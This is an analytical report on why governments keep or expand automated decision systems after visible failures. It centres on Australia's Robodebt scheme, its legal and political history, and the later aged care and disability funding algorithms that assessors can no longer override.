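# Why institutions expand automated systems after they visibly fail

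## What counts as failure, withdrawal and expansion

Governments and companies use software to decide whether someone qualifies for a benefit, how much care an older person receives, and whose file an investigator opens. Courts and public inquiries have found that some of these systems did serious harm. Some of the institutions responsible then switch the system off, some repair it, and many go on to automate more than before.

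Australia moved away from automation and back towards it within a few years. In mid-2020 the federal government ended Robodebt, which used tax records to estimate automatically what welfare recipients owed the state. In the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023), ministers of a later government wrote that the scheme stopped only because the Federal Court had found it unlawful. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) had urged the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. Ministers accepted all 56 recommendations, some only in principle, and in the same document described automation and artificial intelligence as a significant opportunity for the country.

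Ahead of the next budget, that same government decided that human assessors should no longer be able to change the result of the software that sets older people's home care funding, officials told a Senate inquiry covered in The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. The change took effect on 1 November 2025. A month later, Guardian Australia reported a similar plan for the national disability insurance scheme, in which a computer program would generate each person's support plan and staff could not amend it. *Robodebt encore?* (Weisenberger, 2026) reports that Parliament passed a bill on the disability scheme in August 2026, amid denials about automation. The Human Technology Institute, a research centre in Sydney, had described what Parliament was considering as "a major expansion" of automated decisions.

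These moves need not contradict each other, since a rule that sets care funding differs from one that generates false debts. But one might have expected a public failure on Robodebt's scale to make a government slower to take discretion away from its staff. We need to define which kind of system is involved, what counts as a failure, and where to look for the response before we can ask why it did not, or whether it should have.

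### Rules and learned models

An automated decision system is software that makes, or largely determines, decisions about people. People with Disability Australia's *Disability representative organisations call for transparency on ‘Computer-Generated NDIS Plans’* similarly defines such systems as computer systems that automate all or part of an administrative decision. Including partial automation matters because few systems automate the whole decision. The software doesn't have to be artificial intelligence. Australia's health department, in a reply that appears in The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks ‘AI’ v ‘algorithm’ rather than answer the question*, said it knew of no AI in its aged care assessments. Even if that is true, the software can still determine how much care a person gets.

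The aged care software applies fixed rules. Officials or legislators write conditions down in advance, programmers turn them into code, and the same answers always give the same result. The rules are in section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025, and they place each person who qualifies at one of eight funding levels. Anyone with the full rules and a person's answers could in principle check the level by hand. When such a system goes wrong, the rule may be bad, the code may depart from the rule, or someone may have entered the wrong facts. Robodebt had a bad rule. Justice Jennifer Davies held that its automatic estimates gave officials no adequate basis for concluding that someone owed the sum demanded, as iTnews' *Federal Court bins Robodebt’s defective algorithm* reported.

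Other systems contain a model that a computer has fitted to past cases. The builders start with records of people whose outcome they already know, say who was still unemployed after a year, and run a program that finds the weights which best reproduce those outcomes. In logistic regression, a common method, the model adds up a score

s = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where the x's are facts about the person and the b's are the fitted weights, and converts it into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Suppose, with invented numbers, that b₀ is −2, that each month out of work adds 0.1 and that leaving school early adds 0.5. An early school leaver who has been out of work for a year scores −2 + 1.2 + 0.5 = −0.3, which gives a probability of about 43%. Someone who finished school and lost a job yesterday scores −2, or about 12%. If the agency treats everyone above 40% as high risk, it will handle these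 two people differently. The 40% is the agency's own choice and does not come out of the data.

*The Automated Welfare State* (2023), a chapter on automation in social services, reports that Australia's Job Seeker Classification Instrument uses logistic regression to sort unemployed people by their risk of staying unemployed. A Flemish tool for the same purpose uses machine learning on very large data sets. Such predictions do much better than random allocation, but they misclassify some people and don't explain why anyone is at risk. The Flemish tool was 2.6 times as likely to wrongly classify jobseekers as high-risk if they were born abroad.

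A risk model scores people or cases by how likely they are to involve fraud, error or danger, so that an agency can choose whom to investigate. Most risk models are learned from past cases, though officials can also write one by hand from a list of warning signs. A learned model can work as its builders intended, and do better than staff would, but still be wrong about many individuals because it scores each person by their resemblance to earlier ones. There may be no single line of code that caused these errors.

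Automated systems can be dangerous without using learned models. *The Automated Welfare State* uses a scale from the scholar Henman on which risk rises as software goes from recognising patterns, to sorting people into categories, to predicting what will happen to them. The scale seems a fair guide to how hard a system is to check, but a poorer guide to how much harm it will do, since Robodebt did harm without predicting anything.

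### When a person signs the decision

With either kind of software, an official often signs the final decision, and the signature is little evidence of who or what determined it. In Australian aged care, an assessor interviews the older person, for up to three hours in complex cases, and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool. The result is no ongoing home support, entry-level support, or one of the eight funding levels. The assessor writes a support plan around that result, and an official with delegated legal authority approves it.

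The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Aged Care Assessment Manual* (2026) bars assessors from replacing the algorithm's result with a different level of ongoing home support. The screen still has an override button because assessors need it to recommend certain other kinds of care, such as the end-of-life pathway, but using it to move someone from level 5 to level 6 is unlawful. Assessors can add free-text notes about the person, which feed into the support plan but not into the algorithm that sets the funding. The approving official can send a completed form back once for the assessor to correct errors. According to The Medical Republic, when a senator asked what such an official was for, Julia Atkinson of the health department replied that they check that the assessor has filled in the tool properly, and that "the decision taken by the assessor is to run the algorithm."

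So it is more useful to ask about the override, a human official's power to change the system's result in an individual case, than about the signature. This power varies in degree. Germany, Switzerland, Greece and Slovenia also have profiling tools for jobseekers, but their caseworkers keep control and treat the score as advice, while Australian caseworkers have little scope to depart from theirs. An official may also have the power formally but hardly ever use it, because the queue is long or every departure needs a written reason.

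Lawyers also worry that automation can "fetter" an official's discretion. If Parliament has told an official to judge each case on its merits, software that always applies the same preset criteria takes that judgement away without a vote. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2026), which drafts Australia's federal bills, warns departments that Senate committees will look for this in any bill that authorises automated decisions. The aged care rules avoid the objection because they give the official no discretion over the level of home care funding.

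### Visible failure and the four responses

A visible failure is harm or error that the institution has admitted or that a court, inquiry, auditor, regulator or press investigation has publicly established. A court established the failure of Robodebt. In another Australian case, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found that agencies had unlawfully cancelled jobseekers' income support through automated processes under the Targeted Compliance Framework, according to the policy blog Austaxpolicy. The Ombudsman's title, *When the Law Is Changed but the System Isn't*, describes the fault.

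A system can visibly fail without getting most cases wrong. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reported that the Ombudsman found in October 2026 that the health department had administered the aged care tool unreasonably. The investigation did not test whether the tool's results were clinically correct or how often they were wrong, so this is a failure of law and transparency with an unknown error rate. An institution might reasonably treat such a failure differently from proof of mass error, so it helps to note in each case which of the two the public record contains.

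Complaints and suspicions alone do not count as failure, and neither does an abandoned plan. In July 2021 the agency that runs the disability scheme shelved a proposal to score applicants and assign each a provisional budget from a set of 400 templates. Critics attacked it as "robo-planning", but the agency had not yet used it to make decisions about anyone, so an inquiry could not have found that it caused harm.

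An institution can respond to a visible failure in four ways. One is withdrawal, which means ending the use of a system, or of one of its functions, without an automated successor, as happened with Robodebt's automated debt estimates. Someone must then do the work another way or give it up. Much can depend on whether there is a fallback, a working way to do the job without the system, such as trained staff or an older procedure.

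Repair means keeping the system while changing its rules, data, safeguards or name. A name change counts as repair because the underlying system keeps running. The government suspended some of the harshest penalties under the Targeted Compliance Framework for more than two years. Brookes (2026) reports in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* that the government then announced in October 2026 that the penalties would resume after "necessary IT changes" and better guidance and training.

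Replacement means retiring a system and giving its work to a new automated one, as when a town council drops one supplier's faulty fraud score and buys another's. Replacement is easy to report as a withdrawal because the old system is gone.

Expansion means using an automated system for more decisions or more people, or giving it more authority, than before the failure. Its authority can grow without any change to the code. Assessors could override the aged care tool in a 2022 trial, but since November 2025 they cannot override its funding levels.

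Calling a change an expansion does not imply that it was good or bad. Greg Pugh, a senior official in the health department, told the Senate inquiry that under the old system people with similar needs received very different packages depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In some jurisdictions assessors had approved as many as 60% of packages at the highest level, compared with 20–25% overall. If those differences came more from the assessors than from the people they assessed, removing the assessors' discretion could have made the system fairer. Whether it did has to be judged on the evidence, separately for each expansion.

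Any label for a response also needs a date. In 2025, an observer might have taken the suspension of jobseeker penalties for a withdrawal, but by late October 2026 it was plainly a repair.

### Four levels of response

The response to a failure can be measured at four levels, from narrowest to broadest: a single function of the software, the whole system, the agency that runs it, and the entire government or, for a company, its industry. The same failure can produce a different response at each level.

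Take an invented housing ministry with a computer system called ClaimDesk, which registers applications for rent support, calculates payments and flags suspected fraud. A newspaper shows that most of the fraud flags are false, and a court orders the ministry to compensate the tenants. Three years later things might stand like this:

| Level | What has happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Function: the fraud flags | The ministry has switched them off, and staff choose which claims to check | Withdrawal |
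| System: ClaimDesk | It still registers claims and calculates payments, with a new check on incoming data | Repair |
| Agency: the ministry | A new program ranks tenants for repairs and transfers, work that staff used to do | Expansion |
| Government | The tax and immigration offices have begun to score their own cases | Expansion |

A government can end a program that failed and still automate more overall than it did before the scandal. A minister who announces the program's end and a critic who points out the increase can both be right, because the minister is describing one program and the critic is describing the whole government.

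The upper levels are harder to measure. There is no common unit for comparing a withdrawn fraud flag with a new repair ranking, so "expansion" for a whole agency is a rough net judgement, and sometimes the direction will be unclear. A government that has automated steadily for thirty years will show expansion after every failure, and would have shown it without one. For a government, the question is whether the failure slowed the trend, redirected it or made no difference, but nobody can observe the same government without the failure. The nearest evidence is usually what officials wrote and did at the time, including budget papers, legal advice and the reasons they gave for the next system.

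### The question and the cases

The question is what predicts the response to a visible failure at each level. For the function and the system, the question is why some institutions withdraw and others repair or replace. For the agency and the government, it is whether the failure affected later automation at all.

Some of the best public records on this question come from six sets of cases. Australia has Robodebt and the aged care and disability systems that followed. The Dutch tax authority wrongly pursued thousands of parents over childcare benefits. Michigan's unemployment agency ran a system called MiDAS that accused claimants of fraud. England graded school-leavers by algorithm in 2020, and Amsterdam built and tested a model to screen welfare applications. Facial recognition in policing has led to wrongful arrests and local bans. Courts, parliaments, auditors or journalists have documented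 each of these in detail, often using internal papers. The outcomes also differ, which is essential because a set of expansions alone could not show what separates them from withdrawals.

Six cases is a small sample, and famous scandals may have drawn stronger responses than ordinary failures do. The sample leaves out harm that nobody exposed, so it cannot show how often automated systems fail. All six cases come from rich democracies, where a judge can find a government scheme unlawful and a newspaper can print internal emails. Where courts and newspapers cannot do this, many failures would never become visible, and an institution whose failure did come to light might face quite different pressures.

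## Robodebt: a debt scheme that grew under warning

Robodebt has the fullest record of the six cases. The Royal Commission obtained more than 958,000 documents from the Australian government and heard 115 witnesses. Many of its findings therefore rest on what officials wrote to each other at the time. In its overview chapter (Tasmanian Times, *Report*, 2023), the commission judged that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the start of 2017. The government ran it for almost three more years and carried out most of its reviews in that time.

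### How averaging produced a debt

Australian law bases unemployment benefits on what a person earns in each fortnight. Someone who earns nothing in a fortnight can get the full payment for it, even if they earned well earlier in the year. Recipients reported their earnings every fortnight to Centrelink, the payments service of the Department of Human Services. Employers reported earnings to the tax office, but only as a total for a longer period, up to a whole financial year.

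Robodebt used the employers' figures to check the recipients':

1. Software compared the income that employers had reported with the income that the recipient had reported.
2. Where the two differed, the department wrote to the recipient and asked for an explanation online.
3. If the recipient didn't reply, couldn't explain the difference or agreed with the employer's total, the software divided that total evenly across the fortnights of the period.
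4. The software worked out the benefit due in each fortnight on that average income, and treated anything above it as an overpayment.
5. The department demanded the money back. It could add a 10% penalty, deduct the debt from current benefits, take the person's tax refund or call in debt collectors.

A hypothetical single person earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of 2012–13, one of the first three years the scheme covered. The person then lost the job and claimed Newstart Allowance, the main unemployment payment, for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. Averaging spreads the employer's total of A$26,000 evenly over the year, assigning A$1,000 to every fortnight, including those in which the person earned nothing.

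Centrelink reduced the payment as income rose. For an income of y dollars in a fortnight, the reduction that year was:

- nothing, if y was 62 or less
- 0.5 × (y − 62), if y was between 62 and 250
- 94 + 0.6 × (y − 250), if y was above 250

At y = 1,000 the reduction is 94 + 0.6 × 750 = A$544. The full payment was a little over A$490, so on the averaged figures the person should have received nothing. The software would therefore have treated all 13 payments, about A$6,400, as debt, and a penalty would have added another A$640, even though the person owed nothing.

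If another person had earned the same A$26,000 at A$1,000 every fortnight, and hidden it while claiming the same 13 payments, they would really have owed about A$6,400. The annual total cannot show which of the two people Centrelink overpaid. Payslips can, but in most cases the department no longer asked employers for them.

Averaging also tends to err against the recipient. People mostly claim when their earnings drop, so their average over a year is usually higher than their income in the fortnights for which they claimed. The social policy scholar Peter Whiteford reported on Austaxpolicy that very few recipients with earnings had a stable income across a financial year. In 2014, before the launch, a Human Services analysis found that just over 95% of the debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount that staff reached by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary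 of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). That percentage would include differences of a few dollars, so it doesn't measure how much people would overpay, but it should have ruled out averaging as proof of a debt.

### Who had to prove the debt

Human Services had compared its records with tax data for years. Each year it chose the roughly 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read each file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to supply payment details. Officers averaged income only occasionally, usually when the recipient agreed that their pay had been regular. The commission accepted that this was legitimate.

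Robodebt's designers planned 866,857 reviews for the three financial years from 2010–11, about fourteen times as many for each year as before. They expected most of these to be completed entirely online. The savings depended on this because officers had to be paid. The department left the compliance division's telephone number off its letters so that people would have to use the website, and it told officers to send callers to the website too. The older manual review still worked, but using it for every case would have used up much of the saving.

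Without officers to gather evidence, recipients had to disprove the debt themselves. The department asked about income from up to five years earlier, though its own website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed or wouldn't help. Letters went to old addresses, or to online accounts that former recipients no longer checked, and the software averaged the income of people who didn't reply. People who did log on could harm their own case, because the letter told them to confirm their employer's name and the total it had paid them. Many confirmed the total because it was correct for the year, and nobody warned them that the software would then spread it over fortnights in which they hadn't worked. The debt notices didn't explain the calculation, so the mistake was very hard to find.

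According to the department's own figures, by 27 January 2017, 76% of the people subject to the online system had debts that came from averaging, 99,404 people in all. Officials continued to describe averaging as a "last resort".

### What officials knew before the launch

The idea came from compliance staff in Human Services, who were under pressure to review more cases. In a June 2014 minute they claimed that the law already allowed averaging, citing a section that permits it only in specific circumstances. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy and law, disagreed. Its lawyers advised late that year that a debt calculated this way "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". In January 2015 a Social Services official emailed a deputy secretary, Serena Wilson, strongly advising against the proposal. She later agreed in evidence that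 the legal advice in his email was unequivocal.

In a brief dated 12 February 2015, Human Services told Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister, that the proposal would need a change in the law. He signed the brief on 20 February and agreed that the two departments should work on the necessary legislation. By 3 March officials had drafted a Cabinet proposal that did not mention averaging. According to the draft, the scheme needed no legislation and would not change how the government assessed income. Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee approved the measure on 25 March. The Royal Commission found it not credible that anyone closely involved could have believed the scheme itself had changed in those few weeks. To make the scheme lawful, Parliament would have had to retrospectively change the terms on which people had received benefits years before, and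 the commission thought this would certainly have met opposition.

Much of the pressure came from the budget. The government had promised to reduce debt, and Morrison had said he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". The May 2015 budget forecast A$1.7 billion over five years from a welfare integrity package, most of it from Robodebt. The estimate relied on the assumption that unexamined discrepancies would yield debts as the examined ones had. But officers had already reviewed the 20,000 or so most promising files for each of those years and probably recovered most of the money.

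In a pilot in May and June 2015, about 60% of recipients did not respond to the department, far more than the budget estimate had assumed. This meant that averaging would be the usual method once the system ran automatically. Staff drafted a brief on the pilot for the department's secretary, Kathryn Campbell, but a November email relayed word from Mark Withnell, a general manager, that it would not go to her. The commission thought either that she had heard the results orally and preferred not to have them in writing, or that her staff were afraid to bring her bad news.

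The government then budgeted for further savings before it knew whether it would achieve the first ones. Its December 2015 budget update added two more financial years to the scheme, and its December 2016 update added another three.

### The outcry and the repair of 2017

Human Services fully launched the online system in September 2016 and was soon sending 20,000 letters a week. Within three months, newspapers and social media were full of stories about people with demonstrably wrong debts. Some had first heard of their debt from a debt collector. In December the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community welfare organisations, wrote to the minister explaining why averaging gave wrong answers. Reporters also linked the scheme to a young man's suicide. By July 2017 the human services minister, Alan Tudge, knew of at least two people who had died by suicide and whose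 families named the scheme as a factor, but he did not order a comprehensive review.

Tudge did change the system. Human Services paused the online system in January 2017, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), and renamed it Employment Income Confirmation in February. From then until August, the department suspended averaging for people who had received a first letter but had not started or finished their review. It also required a manual step before the software could calculate a debt from averages. The Royal Commission accepted that Tudge partly wanted to make the system easier to use, but found that he also wanted to repair its public image and shield its basic features from scrutiny. The system kept both averaging and the reversed burden of proof.

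Meanwhile the government attacked its critics. Tudge used recipients' personal information in the media to distract from the scheme's problems, and the commission called this an abuse of power. Campbell assured staff that the department had not changed the way it assessed income. The commission found that when an acting secretary asked for legal advice on averaging in January 2017, Campbell told officials to stop work on the advice because she feared the Ombudsman would learn that the scheme might be unlawful.

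The commission regarded the Ombudsman's investigation that year as one of the best chances to end Robodebt. Social Services obtained a new opinion from one of its own lawyers, who wrote that the government could act on averaged income as a last resort but cited no statute or case. Officials gave the Ombudsman this opinion and withheld the 2014 one until investigators asked about earlier advice. They then said that Human Services had since changed the process so that recipients could correct the data, but the proposal had always included that opportunity. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported many technical faults but was satisfied that the system raised accurate debts on the available information and that its rules matched the law.

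From then on, ministers could answer any critic by citing an independent finding in the scheme's favour, and they did, including when a Senate committee made adverse findings. People outside the two departments could reasonably have believed the favourable finding, but the officials who had read the 2014 advice had much less excuse for believing it.

The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where recipients could challenge a debt, was reaching the opposite conclusion. On 8 March 2017 one of its members held that averaging alone was not enough evidence to calculate a debt. Human Services did not appeal. It obtained other evidence for that person, as the tribunal directed, but kept averaging other people's income. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at this level, so other recipients had little chance of hearing about them.

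Warnings from outside experts did not stop the scheme either. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers had nearly finished a critical report for Human Services by June 2017 when, the Royal Commission found, Campbell decided that the department should not receive it. A barrister, Peter Hanks, set out the legal problem at a conference that July, and Human Services' chief counsel sent Campbell a summary the same evening. In April 2018 Terry Carney, a law professor who had served on the tribunal, published an article arguing that the debts lacked legal proof. The article helped to persuade Social Services to consult a law firm, Clayton Utz, which advised in August 2018 that the government could not determine benefits by averaging. Officials did not have the draft advice finalised or act on it.

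### How much the scheme grew

While these warnings accumulated, the government increased the pressure on debtors. In 2018 it began charging interest to more of them. That June, Tudge's successor, Michael Keenan, approved a plan to stop people with Robodebt debts from leaving the country, writing, "We can go harder with this measure." In October the department introduced another version of the scheme.

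Services Australia, which replaced Human Services, lists four successive names for the scheme. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet has published review counts for three of them. "PAYG" in the first name stands for "pay as you go", the system by which employers withhold income tax.

| Name | Began | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| PAYG Manual Intervention Process | 2015 | Not in the published count |
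| Online Compliance Intervention | 2016 | 220,439 |
| Employment Income Confirmation | Early 2017 | 681,292 |
| Check and Update Past Income | October 2018 | 247,459 |

The last two rows add up to 928,751 reviews, about 81% of the published total and more than four times the number before 2017. The share would be somewhat lower if the count included the manual reviews of 2015 and 2016. One person could also have more than one debt. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) counts 794,000 debts against 526,000 people. Even allowing for both, ministers had good grounds to write in 2023 that most of the people harmed were targeted only after the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality had become apparent.

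The outcry didn't cause this growth, which the government had already planned. It planned 866,857 reviews in 2015 and added the later years in December 2016, just before the criticism peaked. It then went ahead with the expansion, whose savings were already in the budget. The scheme also became less automated as it reached more people. The website worked so badly that the government had to let recipients speak to someone, and from 2018 it hired workers from labour companies to take the calls. In its 2017 response, the department involved a person in each averaging decision but made far more of these decisions.

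### Why it stopped in 2019

Two recipients, Masterton and Amato, took their cases to the Federal Court in 2019. In Masterton's case, government lawyers advised Human Services in March that averaging could not establish a debt when the person's income had varied, and that no statute allowed the department to assume otherwise. The department chose to recalculate the debt from other evidence and hope that the case would end, instead of defending averaging in court and getting a ruling. The debt fell to nil. At the lawyers' suggestion, the department also took steps to ask the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers, for an opinion.

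In September the Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data could not show that a debt existed without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income over exactly the period the employer had reported. The government decided to settle Amato's case. On 19 November 2019 the minister for government services announced that the department would no longer raise debts solely from averages, and later that month the court ruled against the scheme's estimates.

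Social Services' lawyers had used much the same reasoning in 2014, and the tribunal, Hanks and Clayton Utz had repeated it. But the government could no longer confine the problem to one person's file, because Amato's case remained after it had dealt with Masterton's, and a Federal Court judgment would have been public and hard to ignore in other cases. The department also had a new secretary, Renée Leon, who had taken over from Campbell in September 2017. The commission found that she was the first to take steps to end the scheme. She had no part in designing it, which would fit escalation of commitment as an explanation, but she too left it running for two years. For part of that time she relied on the chief counsel's assurances that it was lawful.

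### Refunds, settlements and the final cost

Recipients started a class action on the day of the November announcement. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose on the unjust enrichment claim, and the government then promised to refund payments on every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. It repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled what others still owed. Carney puts the total of refunds and cancelled debts at A$1.751 billion.

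In November 2020, on the day set for trial, the government settled the class action and agreed to pay A$112 million more. According to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*, 54% of those who received a payment from the settlement got less than A$300, and one in four got less than A$50. A further settlement in 2025 cost A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million was compensation. Carney puts the total at A$2.4 billion, the sum of the refunds, cancelled debts and two settlements.

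Robodebt lost a net A$565.2 million. The 2015 budget had counted on it for most of a A$1.7 billion saving, but the commission's accounts show that it saved A$406.2 million and cost A$971.4 million to run, suspend and wind back. The prime minister read out these figures in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. The accounts do not estimate the damage to recipients or the wider economy.

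### What ministers and officials said in their defence

The most common defence of Robodebt was that it changed nothing about how the government assessed debts, a claim the commission found to be false. Ministers correctly pointed out that governments of both parties had compared welfare records with tax data and that officials had averaged income before. But officers had previously used averaging rarely and with other evidence.

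Officials also argued that they used the best evidence available and that recipients could always correct it. That was reasonable for people who received a letter, understood it and refused to answer, but most people in the pilot had not responded, many of them perhaps because the letter never reached them. Even when no better evidence is available, a yearly total doesn't prove what somebody earned in a particular fortnight.

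In early 2017 the department also pointed out that about 80% of the first letters, sent in the second half of 2016, had led to a debt once the review ended. Critics said the other 20% were errors, which the department denied. The figure couldn't show which side was right, because averaging had itself produced most of the debts. Some recipients had undoubtedly been overpaid, but the commission could not say how many of the recovered debts would have covered the cost of collecting them if the department had checked payslips.

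RealKM's *Robodebt royal commission findings revealed, individuals referred for criminal prosecution* quotes Morrison calling the commission's findings against him "wrong, unsubstantiated and contradicted by clear documentary evidence". Stuart Robert, the minister who announced the change in November 2019, said he had worked hard to get the legal advice and close the scheme. The commission accepted that he had acted, but found that he had done so less promptly than he claimed. It also found that he had publicly defended the accuracy of the debts with statistics he knew could not be right.

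### Who was responsible

The Royal Commission summed up the causes as "venality, incompetence and cowardice". It found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he didn't ask why a proposal that needed legislation in February no longer needed it in March. It found that Campbell knew the Cabinet proposal was misleading but stayed silent, aware that Morrison wanted the scheme and that the savings depended on averaging. It also found that Withnell had deliberately set out to mislead Cabinet and that Wilson had done the same to the Ombudsman. The commission held that Marise Payne, the human services minister in 2015, could fairly rely on the assurance in the proposal, and it praised Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who had put her objections to Campbell in writing.

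In a sealed chapter, the royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which investigates federal officials. The anti-corruption commission first declined to pursue them, saying that the royal commission had fully explored their conduct, Curtis reported in *National Anti-Corruption Commission drops investigation into six robodebt bureaucrats*. The anti-corruption commission later reconsidered and began an investigation in April 2025, under a deputy commissioner because the commissioner had a conflict of interest involving one of the six.

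The National Anti-Corruption Commission's report, published in March 2026, found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell had always meant averaging to be central to the scheme but had told two Social Services officials that it would not be used. The Commission was not satisfied, however, that he had intended to mislead Cabinet, because colleagues might by then have convinced him that no legislation was necessary. Wilson had left the 2014 advice out of a reply to the Ombudsman and then knowingly made misleading claims about it.

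The anti-corruption investigators found that the other four, including Morrison and Campbell, had not engaged in corrupt conduct as the law defines it. That legal test is narrower than the question of whether they did their jobs properly. The two inquiries also differed on the facts. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the anti-corruption investigators blamed the departments' shortcomings for Morrison's failure to realise that the advice was misleading, whereas the Royal Commission had faulted him for not asking. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, said that the anti-corruption report cleared him of misleading Cabinet.

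Neither Withnell nor Wilson will be prosecuted as a result of the report. The investigators could compel witnesses to answer, but prosecutors cannot use those answers against the witness in a criminal trial. Wilson told the investigators that she had probably removed the 2014 advice from the reply, and they thought a jury would have reasonable doubt without that admission. Centrelink took A$11,500 from Felicity de Somerville's bank account without warning in 2017. She called the decision not to prosecute "grossly disappointing", according to Michael West Media's *'Grossly disappointing'* (2026).

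The anti-corruption commission made no recommendations of its own. It considered that the government had carried out the Royal Commission's reforms of the budget process and of how agencies deal with the Ombudsman, and that these should prevent the same kind of corruption. Those reforms govern what officials tell Cabinet and the Ombudsman. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024) still listed the proposed law on automated decisions as "ongoing".

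## Australia after Robodebt: automated assessment of aged care and disability support

The Royal Commission recommended a law that would let anyone affected by an automated decision seek a review, get an explanation in plain language and look up the rules and algorithms behind the decision. The government accepted this and the proposed audit body in 2023 but has still legislated neither. EconoTimes reported that in October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman found the health department had not complied with either recommendation in running its aged care software.

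Parliament has continued to authorise automation one statute at a time. The usual provision lets the head of an agency arrange for a computer program to make decisions under an Act, and treats those decisions as the agency head's own. Without such a provision, a court may doubt that a decision was made. In *Pintarich*, a 2018 tax case, the Federal Court held that a computer-generated letter was not a decision because no official had reached a conclusion. The Medical Republic's *Automated decision-making transparency slammed by OAIC* reports that the federal information commissioner identified 23 agencies with statutory permission to automate decisions, and found a lack of transparency about how they used it. From 10 December 2026, an amendment to the Privacy Act will require agencies and companies to state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions their programs make or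 help to make.

When Robodebt began, social security law already allowed a computer's decision to count as the department's, but that provision could not supply evidence that a debt existed. Averaging income required a change to the income rules themselves, which officials avoided seeking in 2015. Since then, ministers have sought legislation first. That meets the Federal Court's objection to Robodebt, but legislation can also make a bad rule lawful.

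Aged care legislation contains a small example, a part of a 2025 Act headed "Automation of administrative action" (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025). According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Aged care legislation summary of amendments* (2025), the changes allow a computer to give people "means not disclosed" status if they don't supply requested information in time. People with that status can face the highest fees. Robodebt also penalised people who did not reply, but the new power has a clear legal basis and doesn't invent an income for anyone. Someone could still be charged more because a request went to an old address.

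### Jobseeker payments: new law, old software

The Targeted Compliance Framework is the penalty system for people on unemployment benefits who miss appointments or don't look for work as required. Software records each failure and suspends the payment, and repeated failures lead to penalties that end in cancellation. In 2022 Parliament changed the law so that cancellation was no longer automatic and an official had to consider whether it was justified, but the agencies did not change the software to match. In 2025 the Ombudsman found that they had unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024.

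From the outside, each of these cancellations looked lawful. A standing auditor could have found the fault in 2023 by comparing the code with the statute. The Commonwealth Ombudsman now does some of this work, one system or one complaint at a time. Its *What if the computer is wrong* began with one man's complaint about his family's visas. It recommended that the Department of Home Affairs check its safeguards for automated decisions, and it drew the same lesson for other agencies. But the Ombudsman can only recommend changes and ask agencies how they intend to respond.

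The government plans to resume the penalties after IT changes that would make the software comply with the law. The plan does not settle whether software should suspend the income of very poor people at all.

### How the aged care tool sets a level of funding

Since July 2024, assessors have used the Integrated Assessment Tool, which combines 11 questionnaires and scales that researchers had already tested separately. One algorithm turns the answers into a funding level, and another assigns a priority category for home support. An article in Aged Care Insite argues that each of the 11 parts has its own error rate and that these errors compound when the tool combines the parts.

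If each scale were right 95% of the time (an invented figure) and the errors were independent, the chance that all 11 were right would be 0.95¹¹, or about 57%. The effect on funding could be much smaller, because a mistake on one scale matters only if it moves the person across the boundary between two levels, and mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel out. The effect would be worse if several scales missed the same thing, such as dementia in someone who is still physically fit. According to the article, no study has examined how well the combined assessment predicts which services people later use or how they fare.

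Even perfect assessment scales would not determine how much funding a person should get for each combination of answers. In *Senate Speech*, Senator Paul Scarr quoted Lynda Henderson, a critic who did not object to the questions but called the scoring algorithm "ridiculously simplistic".

Scarr also found the ban on overrides in a user guide for assessors, on page 37. Section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules does not mention overriding, but it rules it out by leaving assessors no discretion over the level. The Ombudsman read the law the same way. This makes the tool harder to challenge than Robodebt was. A Robodebt recipient could show that the debt did not exist in law, but in aged care, if the answers are correct, the resulting level is the lawful one, even if it suits the person badly.

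### Why assessors lost the override

The health department removed the override in November 2025 mainly because assessors' decisions varied by region. The department has also said that aged care funding is limited and that standard assessments allocate it consistently and equitably. If one region's assessors are generous and the budget is fixed, people elsewhere wait longer or get less.

The government also stresses that people still do the assessing. The Aged Care Minister, Sam Rae, denied that computers alone determined support levels. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* records that in December 2024 the department awarded A$1.5 billion in five-year contracts to organisations that carry out assessments. Robodebt's savings, by contrast, depended on not paying compliance officers. Removing the override saves little or nothing on staff, so any saving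 must come from the higher levels of care that assessors can no longer grant.

The regional differences prove that the old system was inconsistent, but they don't show which assessors were right. Two assessors could still record the same person's answers differently under the new rule, so some of the old discretion probably survives in how they fill in the form, where it is harder to see. A consistent rule could also set everyone's funding too low.

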